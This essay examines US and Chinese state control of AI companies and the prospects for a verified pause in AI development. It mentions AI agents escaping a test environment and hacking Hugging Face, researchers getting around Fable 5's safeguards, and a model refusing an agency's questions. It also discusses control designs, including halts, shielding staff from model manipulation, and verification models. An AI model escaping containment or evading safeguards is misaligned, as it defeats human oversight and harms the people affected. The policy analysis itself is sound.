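Players in RAND's exercises wanted to switch off machines owned by private companies but found no easy way to do it. The American government did not own Anthropic, but in June 2026 it got the company to withdraw its two newest models from every customer on the same day. Whether such power makes a late pause more likely depends on how a government uses it. A state that controls AI companies can order them to stop training, but it can also order them to speed up, or it can keep the best models for itself.

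### From reporting to ownership

Reporting requirements are a light form of state control. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government when they planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls the order the only binding federal regulation specifically on the development of the most advanced AI. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

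A government can go further by testing models before release or deciding who may use them. Under priority contracts, companies must take the government's orders ahead of everyone else's. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act also lets a president control the distribution of essential materials and services. A president might therefore reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a leading model. This would effectively ban private training of leading models without changing who owns the companies, though a president probably could not do it without Congress or the courts.

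In a joint project, the state brings the companies' researchers and hardware together under its direction. In the strongest form of control, the state owns the companies.

| Form of control | American example or proposal | Does it reach training? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Biden's 2023 order, since revoked | Yes, but only as information |
| Testing before release | Trump's order of June 2, 2026 | Barely: developers can ask for an early assessment |
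| Control of access | Restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models, June 2026 | Indirectly |
| Priority contracts | Powers in the Defense Production Act | Possibly, by reserving computing power |
| Joint project | The 2024 commission's "Manhattan Project-like" program | Yes |
| Ownership | Senator Blackburn's draft; talk of equity stakes | Only if ownership brings control |

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. This proposal is near the far end of the range of state control, but it wouldn't require the government to own any AI company, since the original Manhattan Project relied heavily on private contractors. The program's mission would be the obstacle to a pause, because stopping would mean abandoning the purpose it was created for.

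The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects the United States to move along this range in stages, with outright nationalization only after everything else has failed or a crisis has struck. It argues that soft nationalization is already under way. The government can get most of what it wants from a private company that depends on it, without the difficult questions about compensation, patents and the constitution that seizing the company would raise. The article lists four things that could push Washington further: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, an advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. A late pause would come up under the same conditions, so governments may be taking more control of AI companies just as they start to discuss stopping them.

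Two proposals go as far as government ownership, and both are vague. According to The Cairo Review, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. The article describes this as early contingency planning, which seems right, since language in a draft bill isn't binding. It also reports that in early June Trump showed interest in public equity stakes in the leading AI companies. His administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

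An equity stake could make a pause harder. A government that owned a tenth of Anthropic would lose money if training stopped, and it might still lack the votes to stop training. More people came to share that financial interest in November, when Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper *Adevărul*, reported that the offering raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. At that price, a tenth of Anthropic would cost about $150 billion.

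### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Claude was already running on classified American military systems when the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over its terms of use. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on ruling out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Anthropic refused Hegseth's request to drop these two limits.

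On March 3 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally gives to firms tied to foreign adversaries. The designation lets the department bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products. He relied on two laws, and the difference between them decided the court cases that followed. 10 U.S.C. § 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers the risk that "any person" will do so, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

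Anthropic challenged both designations and won one case. On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation under § 3252. She found that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under FASCSA.

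Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a potential military operation would violate its terms. The Pentagon argued people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found the concern reasonable even though the company had no hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA also required malice. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because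 the full court has reversed several rulings that favored the executive.

The ruling makes it hard for an AI company to restrain a military customer. Anthropic's limits covered only how the armed forces used a model they already had. If those limits count as a security risk, the department would probably object even more strongly to a company that decided on its own to stop building better models.

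Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays the interview, quotes him as saying that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two Anthropic has defended in public, and the two sides may disagree about what is in dispute. Michael also said the department no longer used Claude for "war activities". CNBC reported that the department had used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed.

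### An exception for Mythos

The National Security Agency is part of the department that excluded Anthropic, but it kept using the company's Mythos model. Explaining the exception in May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, because the model was especially good at finding and patching software weaknesses.

The Cairo Review adds that Anthropic has placed software engineers inside the agency to help with cyber operations against China. If so, the company and the agency were working closely while their lawyers fought over whether the company was a threat. Both could have good reasons, since the disputed limits concern autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and an agency that breaks into foreign networks may not need either.

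The exception also suggests how a defense ministry might behave during a late pause. The Pentagon was prepared to defend its rule in court, but it made an exception for Mythos because the model was too useful to give up. An international agreement would have more force than a departmental rule, but officials would still be tempted to exempt every system that proved exceptionally good at something.

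### The order of June 2

Mythos also pushed the White House toward a general policy on new models. The result was Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a secret process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

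A developer of such a model can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else. The government and the developer together pick "trusted partners", who get the model early so they can use it to protect critical infrastructure. Trump ruled out any mandatory license or permit for new models.

The signed order was weaker than an earlier version, which Trump was due to sign in May. He postponed the ceremony because he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other figures in the industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to a comparison of the texts by the lobbying firm BGR (2026, *Artificial Intelligence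 Innovation and Security Executive Order*).

The order gives a defense agency an official role in judging new models. If the United States ever needed to decide which systems a pause should cover, the agency's secret tests would be an obvious starting point. But the tests measure only cyber capabilities. They could miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at improving other AI systems, which is the kind of model a late pause would most need to cover.

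### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the government used compulsion. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

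On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs an export license for something it could previously sell without one. The letter required a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either of two Anthropic models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the security concern. The company couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

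The Commerce Department's legal basis for the controls was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department cited its power to control emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology, and its published opinions had long implied that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

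Anthropic disputed the danger as well. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws. The company did this testing itself and had an interest in the result, but it also said that government researchers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

On June 26 the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, so American organizations that protect critical infrastructure got it back first. The department lifted all the controls on June 30, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company's list includes earlier government access to its most capable models, computing power for government testing, and staff to work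 with the testers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked, rather than ordered, OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on June 26. Quartz (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". He also said this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but it had just watched the government force Anthropic's models offline, so refusing would have looked risky.

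Both companies asked the administration for a regular review process instead of case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

### Did any of this reach development?

One reading of these events is that security agencies held back public releases while keeping their own access, and did not restrict the development of new models. Much of the evidence fits this reading. The June 2 order gives the government a model weeks before anyone else and leaves the developer free to train the next one. The June 26 exemptions restored Mythos 5 to selected organizations while the public still had no access to Fable 5. The administration had also revoked Biden's reporting rule, the only federal measure that required companies to disclose large training runs in advance.

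The reading is less accurate about who acted. The letter to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department, and the request to OpenAI came from two White House offices. The Cairo Review infers that intelligence agencies probably took part in the Fable 5 decision. The Pentagon, the best-documented defense actor in these events, did nearly the opposite of what the reading predicts. It demanded fewer limits on a model and gave up much of its own access when the company refused.

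It is also unclear whether the government kept its access throughout. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users on June 12, which would have included any officials who used them. Its other models stayed available, so the security agencies could have continued with older ones. If the administration had cared only about its own supply, it would have written a narrower letter.

The strongest counter-evidence is that the June 12 letter also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, including those working in the United States, from using the two models. AI companies employ many foreign researchers and use their newest models in their own research, so the letter must have interfered with development to some extent. Two weeks later the department allowed those employees to use Mythos 5, which suggests that it hadn't set out to slow research, though it had shown that it could.

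Restrictions on release can also slow development by reducing the sales that help companies pay for expensive training. Anthropic warned that the standard the government had applied to Fable 5 would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if it covered the whole industry. An 18-day restriction on one company did not slow development in this way, but a year-long restriction might. It would also weaken the companies without weakening a government that could pay for training itself.

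The reading is right about development, with a small exception, but wrong to treat the security agencies as the source of the restraint. These episodes are limited evidence about a late pause because nobody in them asked officials to halt the training of models. Officials were dealing with hackers and foreign spies, and withholding a model from the public is a sensible answer to both. It does nothing about the risk that a system escapes its developer's control, which could happen before release.

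Release controls may even make a late pause harder to negotiate. Chinese officials can learn a great deal about American progress by using the models that American companies sell. If the most capable models go first to the National Security Agency and then to a secret list of partners, Chinese officials will see less and have more reason to suspect that the United States is further ahead than it admits.

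### Would a single state project make a pause easier?

If Washington extended its control as far as a joint project, it would have fewer people to persuade to pause. Several companies now compete to train the leading models, and a company that stops alone loses ground to the others. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival got ahead. One project could set a single standard for when to stop. The moratorium on nuclear tests is an encouraging precedent. Eisenhower could halt American testing with one decision because the government ran all of it.

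Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralized government AI project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should create one. Much of her answer concerns ways to halt work. Any technician who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could have a training run halted at once through a designated colleague. The project would keep that colleague away from the model in case it tried to manipulate them. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt, for instance if a rival state threatened to attack.

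A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would make the final decisions on safety. The project would need approval from a supermajority of the board before training, after the main phase of training, before using the model for its own research, and before giving the model wider access to other systems. Each time, the technical staff would have to show that the model was safe, so the board could stop the project without proving that the model was dangerous. She doubts that anyone can yet show this for models much more capable than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

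She also wants a separate team, perhaps at one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, to develop ways to verify an international agreement. This team would be outside the secret core of the project so that it could work with foreign researchers. A risk-monitoring team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at every stage. Its estimates could help when a defense ministry and government scientists disagree about the risk, as in the earlier worked example, because both would at least be assessing the same system.

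The first objection concerns the project's purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse herself expects that the government would create it to reach artificial general intelligence before its adversaries, and asks its leaders to "retain the option" of giving up that goal. Large organizations seldom use such options, as the Manhattan Project showed, and many careers in Washington would depend on the next model of a project with thousands of employees and its own data centers.

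The Atomic Energy Commission is a discouraging precedent for Hastings-Woodhouse's board, since the commission's chairman and scientific advisers could not stop the hydrogen bomb. A board with binding votes would be harder to overrule, but Congress could take back its authority, and a president who believed that China was months from a decisive advantage would surely ask Congress to do so. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes protected channels for dissent, with a representative to speak for anyone who wants to stay anonymous. Oppenheimer's loss of his security clearance shows why staff might still hesitate to use them.

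Secrecy is the hardest problem for a pause between two countries. The proposal to cut the project's data centers off from outside networks would protect the model from theft but also hide it from everyone else. A visible project might provoke the Chinese attack that Katzke and Futerman fear. If the project were well hidden, however, China might be unable to tell whether it had stopped, so a halt would be difficult to prove even if it were easy to order.

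A state project would therefore probably make a halt quicker to carry out but less likely to be agreed. Congress could change that by writing stopping rules into the project's founding law and funding the verification team before the project had a large budget to defend. The government could also get some of the benefits without a joint project if it required companies to report large training runs and had clear authority over the computing power they use. A president could then enforce an agreed pause on private companies directly, and would have no military project to protect.

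### How China steers its companies

China's government already has much authority over the leading AI companies, though it mostly doesn't own them. The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering". Officials can review a company's cybersecurity, require it to register its models, decide who gets computing power from state-owned firms, and give informal instructions through the Communist Party. The government's current five-year plan also covers model evaluation and a national system for monitoring and allocating computing power.

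If Beijing seized the companies, it could destroy what makes them useful, because their researchers can leave and a company that answered mainly to officials might fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harsher measures if, for instance, an indispensable company resisted guidance, a war over Taiwan began, or an American company crossed a dangerous threshold first. Even then, it expects Beijing to tighten licensing and require government access before any change of ownership.

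Chinese leaders could probably impose a halt on their companies faster than an American president could. They could also restart training with less public notice, since Chinese companies are unlikely to complain publicly or sue, as Anthropic did. Outside observers would therefore learn less from the companies' behavior and depend more on inspections.

The Cairo Review also claims there is no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in their country's military industry, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States. A lack of public evidence means less in China, where contracts are harder to see. Chinese analysts already cite Anthropic's engineers at the National Security Agency as proof that American companies serve the state, and American analysts often say that Chinese companies are effectively nationalized. If each side regards the other's companies as part of its defense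 establishment, both would see a pause that exempted commercial AI as a loophole for the other's military.

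## How defense officials answered calls to slow down

Pentagon officials have twice turned down a prominent public call to slow AI development, giving much the same answer each time. The first call came in March 2023, when its supporters had forecasts but few incidents to cite. The second came in September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked a company, and this time the heads of leading AI companies were among those asking.

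### The refusal of 2023

Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed the 2023 open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered all the key developers.

John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, rejected the call for a pause at an intelligence conference in St. Louis on May 24, speaking for the intelligence agencies as well as the Defense Department. According to Demarest, he argued that a pause risked handing leadership in AI to China or Russia, and that the United States, unlike them, applied AI responsibly. The second argument concerns how armed forces use AI, so it does little to address the signatories' worry that developers couldn't understand or control the systems they were building.

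The six-month pause Sherman rejected would also have left most of the Pentagon's AI work alone. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had counted at least 685 AI projects there by early 2021, some of them tied to major weapons. All of them had begun before GPT-4 existed, and the pause covered only more powerful systems. The low military value of what they would give up helped the Joint Chiefs accept the 1963 test ban, but the same consideration did not persuade Sherman. One difference is that Kennedy's negotiators had a Soviet signature, while nobody could offer Sherman a Chinese promise to pause.

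Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, raised a better objection. In Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems*, he worried that the United States would fall six months to a year behind its adversaries, and doubted that anyone could enforce a pause on them. His doubt about enforcement also applies to a mutual pause, so diplomats would have to answer it even if China agreed to stop.

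### The calls of September 2026

By September 2026, people calling for a slowdown had much more evidence. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, later resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for AI models to improve more slowly. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July could take over the whole internet. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, by Martin, a former Treasury official who worked on reviews of foreign investment. Martin explains that they asked for a slowdown rather than a halt because many people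 in the industry assume somebody will eventually build any technology that is possible, and so think an indefinite pause is impractical. They hope instead to slow development enough for safeguards to catch up.

Martin also describes the companies as in a prisoner's dilemma, since none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, although Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering.

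Trump rejected the calls on September 14. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) quoted his posts calling the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Defense Department responded to the warnings about risk by attacking the politics of the people making them, posting a graphic on X that promoted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members worry about AI.

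### Meink, Michael, Stanton and Stanley

Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told Politico that AI is a race the United States must not lose, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. Before the September debate, he had already written in his foreword to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* that "we must accelerate", and had told every leader in the service to dismantle barriers to AI.

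In a television interview on September 16, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, opposed both government ownership of AI companies and rules that apply before a product's release, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He preferred to enforce existing laws when something went wrong. He found the Hugging Face attack concerning but said he didn't know what regulation would have prevented it. He also thought some people were spreading fear in ways that would help established companies.

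Michael then suggested that companies could voluntarily pause some of their work while they studied the risks. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made a similar point on X, the Los Angeles Times reported, saying that companies frightened by their own unreleased models should slow down without asking anyone's permission. The dispute with Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon would resent any limit a supplier set for itself, and Michael's remark is some evidence against that. But the remark was easy to make, and if Martin is right about the prisoner's dilemma, few companies will pause alone for long.

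Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who leads the Pentagon's information systems agency and its cyber defense command, had the strongest military reason to want more time. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zekâ Pentagon’u köşeye sıkıştırdı*, citing the Washington Post, he said that rapid progress in AI had brought a tenfold increase in cyber vulnerabilities and that the department had put off maintaining its systems for too long. He proposed repairing the networks. A slowdown would give him more time for repairs but would also delay the AI tools that find the flaws, so his evidence can support either slowing AI development or continuing it.

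Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, warned against "unilateral disarmament" on September 23, hours before Xi Jinping was due in the United States. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) also reported the warning. According to MeriTalk, Stanley also acknowledged that any new technology carries risks, said American industry was ahead and would stay ahead, and wanted to use its commercial dominance for military purposes.

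### What "unilateral disarmament" leaves out

Stanley's phrase fits the pause bill that Sanders introduced that day, because Congress can bind only companies within reach of American law. It doesn't fit the international pause that Sanders had urged on Trump and Xi, along with a ban on superintelligence.

The phrase fits Amodei's essay less well. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordination across the industry, and then global cooperation. Stanley could reply that the first two steps would slow only Americans if global cooperation never followed. That would be a reasonable objection to the order of the steps, but not to global cooperation itself.

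"Disarmament" is also a strange word for a pause. A country disarms by giving up weapons, whereas the Pentagon would keep every model it already uses. "Freeze" would be more accurate. The word makes sense if Stanley already thinks of AI as an arms race, because an official who takes the race for granted will naturally hear any request to slow down as a request to disarm. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) notes that Hegseth used "AI arms race" in his January memorandum in a sentence about system architecture, without arguing that there was one.

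None of the reported remarks by Sherman, Meink, Michael or Stanley address a halt that would bind China and that inspectors could verify. Their silence is only weak evidence that they would oppose one. Stanley spoke on the day Xi arrived, when welcoming a mutual pause would have weakened his president's bargaining position. All four were civilian officials of the administration they served, and to endorse a pause, the three who spoke in 2026 would have had to contradict a president who had just called the danger a hoax. The Joint Chiefs gave their verdict on the 1963 test ban only after the three governments had signed it, and they would probably not volunteer one on an AI treaty that nobody has drafted.

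House Speaker Mike Johnson made the same one-sided argument in the Los Angeles Times, rejecting a moratorium because China would overtake the United States. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that Chinese developers were using American models to improve their own, which he called theft, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* (2026).

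The two claims are in tension. The more China's progress depends on copying, the more an American slowdown would also slow China, much as the follower in Gan's model takes longer to catch a leader that has stopped. If China can improve its models without copying, Johnson is right to worry. The case against even a one-sided slowdown depends heavily on how much of China's progress comes from copying, but nobody in this exchange estimated that.

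### Dissent among officers, former officials and Congress

In May, the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reported unease about battlefield AI inside the armed forces, but such caution is far from support for a pause.

Admiral Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs from 2007 to 2011, went further after he retired. He signed the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The statement is short and does not address inspection or what the armed forces would get in return. Mullen's signature therefore does not show what he would have advised in office if he had received an intelligence report on a secret Chinese program.

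*DoD & AGI Preparedness*, by the former Pentagon official Mark Beall (2025), contains the most developed argument from someone with a defense background. Beall described two races. The first is the competition with China for economic and military supremacy, which he wants the United States to win. The second is humanity's race against time to avoid losing control of superintelligence, which no country can win by building it first. He warned that confusing the two "invites catastrophe".

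Beall therefore wanted a "grand bargain" with China and a treaty on artificial general intelligence, since in his view nobody yet knows how to build advanced AI that people can reliably steer. He paired this with a hard military program:

- tighter export controls
- faster work on Trump's Golden Dome missile defense
- plans to deter raids, missile strikes and assassinations aimed at AI projects
- much faster adoption of AI by the armed forces
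- alignment research funded on the scale of the Manhattan Project
- early warning of foreign programs

Several items resemble the safeguards of 1963, and with them a general could support the treaty without feeling that the country had weakened its defenses. Others would make the treaty harder to get. If the United States offers a pause while improving its missile defenses and tightening chip controls, a Chinese planner may conclude that the Americans want to lock in their lead.

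Beall's argument is weakest where it separates the two races. The armed forces want the next general-purpose model for hacking, intelligence and planning, and the same model may help researchers build its successor. A halt early enough to prevent superintelligence would probably also limit the ordinary competition that Beall wants to win. His argument works best if negotiators can set a limit well above what the armed forces need and well below what might escape control, but he gave no such limit. In May 2025 he thought perhaps 1,000 days were left to act, and almost half of them had passed when Stanley spoke.

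The other public dissent came from members of Congress. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, argued that an AI that breaks into websites and damages systems threatens the Pentagon as much as any other organization. According to Népszava, he added that the Pentagon could assess risks very well but had so far avoided doing so here. He was arguing that losing control of AI is a military problem, an argument Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells didn't find in their 25 texts. It is the argument most likely to interest someone in Stanton's position.

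Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed placing independent government auditors inside AI companies and creating a federal "kill switch" for agents in an emergency. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working with Democrats on legislation against catastrophic risks such as AI-designed biological weapons. Representative Greg Casar described a tougher bill on superintelligence in a clip transcribed in Grabien's *We Should Treat AI as We Treat Biochemical and Nuclear Weapons*. He modeled it on American nuclear law, under which a company that tries to build a nuclear weapon can be shut down and individuals can be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

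### How China's defense minister answered

Dong Jun, China's defense minister, spoke on September 16 at the Xiangshan Forum, an annual security conference in Beijing. According to The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight*, he asked countries to hold security dialogues on AI, outer space and the deep sea, and to strengthen risk assessment and rules. CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* reports that he wanted the major powers to take the lead. Hürriyet Daily News adds that he criticized exclusive blocs and a "zero-sum mindset", and called for narrowing the development gaps between countries.

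Dong sounded much friendlier to restraint than his American counterparts that week, but he asked for talks and rules, and the reported passages contain nothing about slowing development. A country that is behind can support rules on military use and smaller gaps between countries without giving anything up. The Straits Times also notes that at least seven university laboratories that support China's armed forces had been trying to obtain advanced Nvidia chips.

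Few senior Americans heard him in person. CNA, citing the South China Morning Post, says the Pentagon's principal director for China withdrew days before the forum, leaving a brigadier general from the embassy to lead the delegation. The Straits Times says the director attended. Either way, the delegation was too junior to negotiate on military AI.

Defense officials from other countries were more openly worried. The Standard's *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* quotes Pakistan's defense secretary, who said new technology was "compressing the strategic timeline", and Thailand's defense minister, who thought it was more urgent to build an international order than to settle who became most powerful. They were mainly concerned with how armies use AI and how little time it leaves for decisions.

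China's civilian agencies were less consistent. The Los Angeles Times reports that on September 14 the country's spy chief warned that AI could endanger the Communist Party's hold on power, while a foreign ministry spokesperson complained of "fearmongering" in the American debate. The armed forces' news site, 中国军网, ran the ministry's answer under the headline *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, which means roughly that spreading stories of an AI threat serves nobody's interest. The spy chief's warning is the better sign for a late pause, because the danger to the Party gives a Chinese security agency its own reason to fear the technology.

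### From the summit to the Super Intelligence Force

Trump's tone changed within two weeks of his "hoax" posts, in which he also accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". Associated Press' *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate* (2026) reported his plans for dinner with Amodei on September 27. By then, Trump and Xi had agreed at their summit to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. According to The Express Tribune, China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" rather than the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

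On September 29 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The auditors could still matter later, because a government that wanted to verify a halt would need people who already knew how the companies worked. In the same week, Defense One reported that Hegseth was planning an "Autonomous Warfare Command".

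Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the post gives Clayton a leading role in domestic technology and economic policy. According to Hindustan Times, Michael is one of three vice chairs, Hegseth and Vance are members, and Sacks takes part from outside the government. The other vice chairs lead the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office.

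An intelligence chief now leads domestic AI policy, and the same official would have to tell the president whether China was complying with a pause. This could help, because the person designing an agreement would know what the agencies can detect. The arrangement also gives the defense establishment an early say over any proposal.

In October, The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reported that Michael was ready to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that didn't cooperate. A month earlier, he had wanted to keep the government out of the companies' way. The two positions are compatible if he objects to rules that bind the government as well as the companies, since export controls let officials decide case by case. The president could use the same powers to enforce a pause.

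| Measure | Whom it binds | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | American developers, if it becomes law | A pause until safeguards are in place |
| Trahan–Obernolte bill | American developers, if it becomes law | Auditors could watch it; no halt |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Neither government's developers | None |
| Trump and Xi's agreement on human involvement in military decisions | Both governments, by their leaders' word | None: it concerns use |
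| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | None directly |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nobody: it advises the president | None so far |

The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, so its findings are due in February 2027 if the count began in October. Its reported subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. It will also consider whether companies should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. Representative Trahan complained that it had no strategy backed by Congress. A mutual pause isn't among the reported subjects, although an official could raise one under standards for advanced models.

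## Verification and the terms of a pause

If a member of the Super Intelligence Force proposed a mutual pause, the Pentagon would ask how the United States could know that China had stopped, and what Chinese inspectors would learn while checking on the United States. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the conflict between these two concerns is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons.

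### Why states refuse inspectors

Arms races are expensive, and two states could save money by agreeing on limits. A state could calm its rival's fear of cheating by admitting inspectors everywhere, but inspectors who look for banned weapons also learn about whatever else is nearby. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information to win a war or an arms race than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection does both, and the two states go on arming.

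In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state watches another that might arm in secret. Let λ be the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitors notice it. G is what the cheat gains from succeeding rather than being punished, and S is the benefit of the deal that the other side can use to reward compliance. If we leave out the cost of arming and the discount on the future, the state complies when

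[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG

The left side is the reward the cheat stands to lose, weighted by the chance that its cheating is detected. Suppose G is five times S. If the secret program has a 5% chance of success in each period, monitors need a 21% chance of detecting it. At 10% they need 44%, and at 15% they need 71%, so faster weapons research requires closer inspection. The model also assumes that everybody notices when a secret program succeeds, which is doubtful for AI because a state could secretly use a better AI model for months. Monitors would therefore need a higher chance of detection than these figures.

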